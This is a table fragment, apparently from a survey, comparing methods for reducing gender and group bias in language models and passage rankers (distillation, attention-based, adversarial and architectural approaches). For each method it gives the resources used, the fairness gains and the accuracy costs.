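| Delobelle and Berendt | Teacher's probabilities | No | Gendered word pairs | Mixed; little gain over ordinary distillation in English | Up to 1 point in Dutch, more in English |
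| Gaci and colleagues (AttenD) | Attention to group words | No | Short word lists | BERT's preference for stereotypes fell from 60.5% to 54.6% | Up to 1 point |
| Wang and colleagues (READ) | Attention, using a biased partner model | No | None | 3 to 13 points better where shortcuts fail | 4 to 8 points on ordinary data |
| Lee and Lee | Student's last layer and example weights | No | A few labelled examples for tuning | Worst group 89.5% on hair colour, against 84.4% with ordinary distillation | 3 points of average accuracy |
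| Tiwari and colleagues | Example weights in distillation | No | A few labelled examples for tuning | Worst group 89.6% on the same task | 3 points of average accuracy |
| Rekabsaz and colleagues (AdvBert) | Ranker's training, using an adversary | Yes, trained on labels | Gender of training passages | Significantly more neutral results | No significant loss with a suitable version |
| Bigdeli and colleagues | Choice of negatives | Yes, trained on labels | Gendered word list | Gender bias down by about a quarter | Extra sorting of candidate passages |
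| Afzali and colleagues (Backpack) | Ranker's architecture | Yes, trained on labels | Gendered word pairs | Gender bias down 17% | Mean reciprocal rank down 3% |
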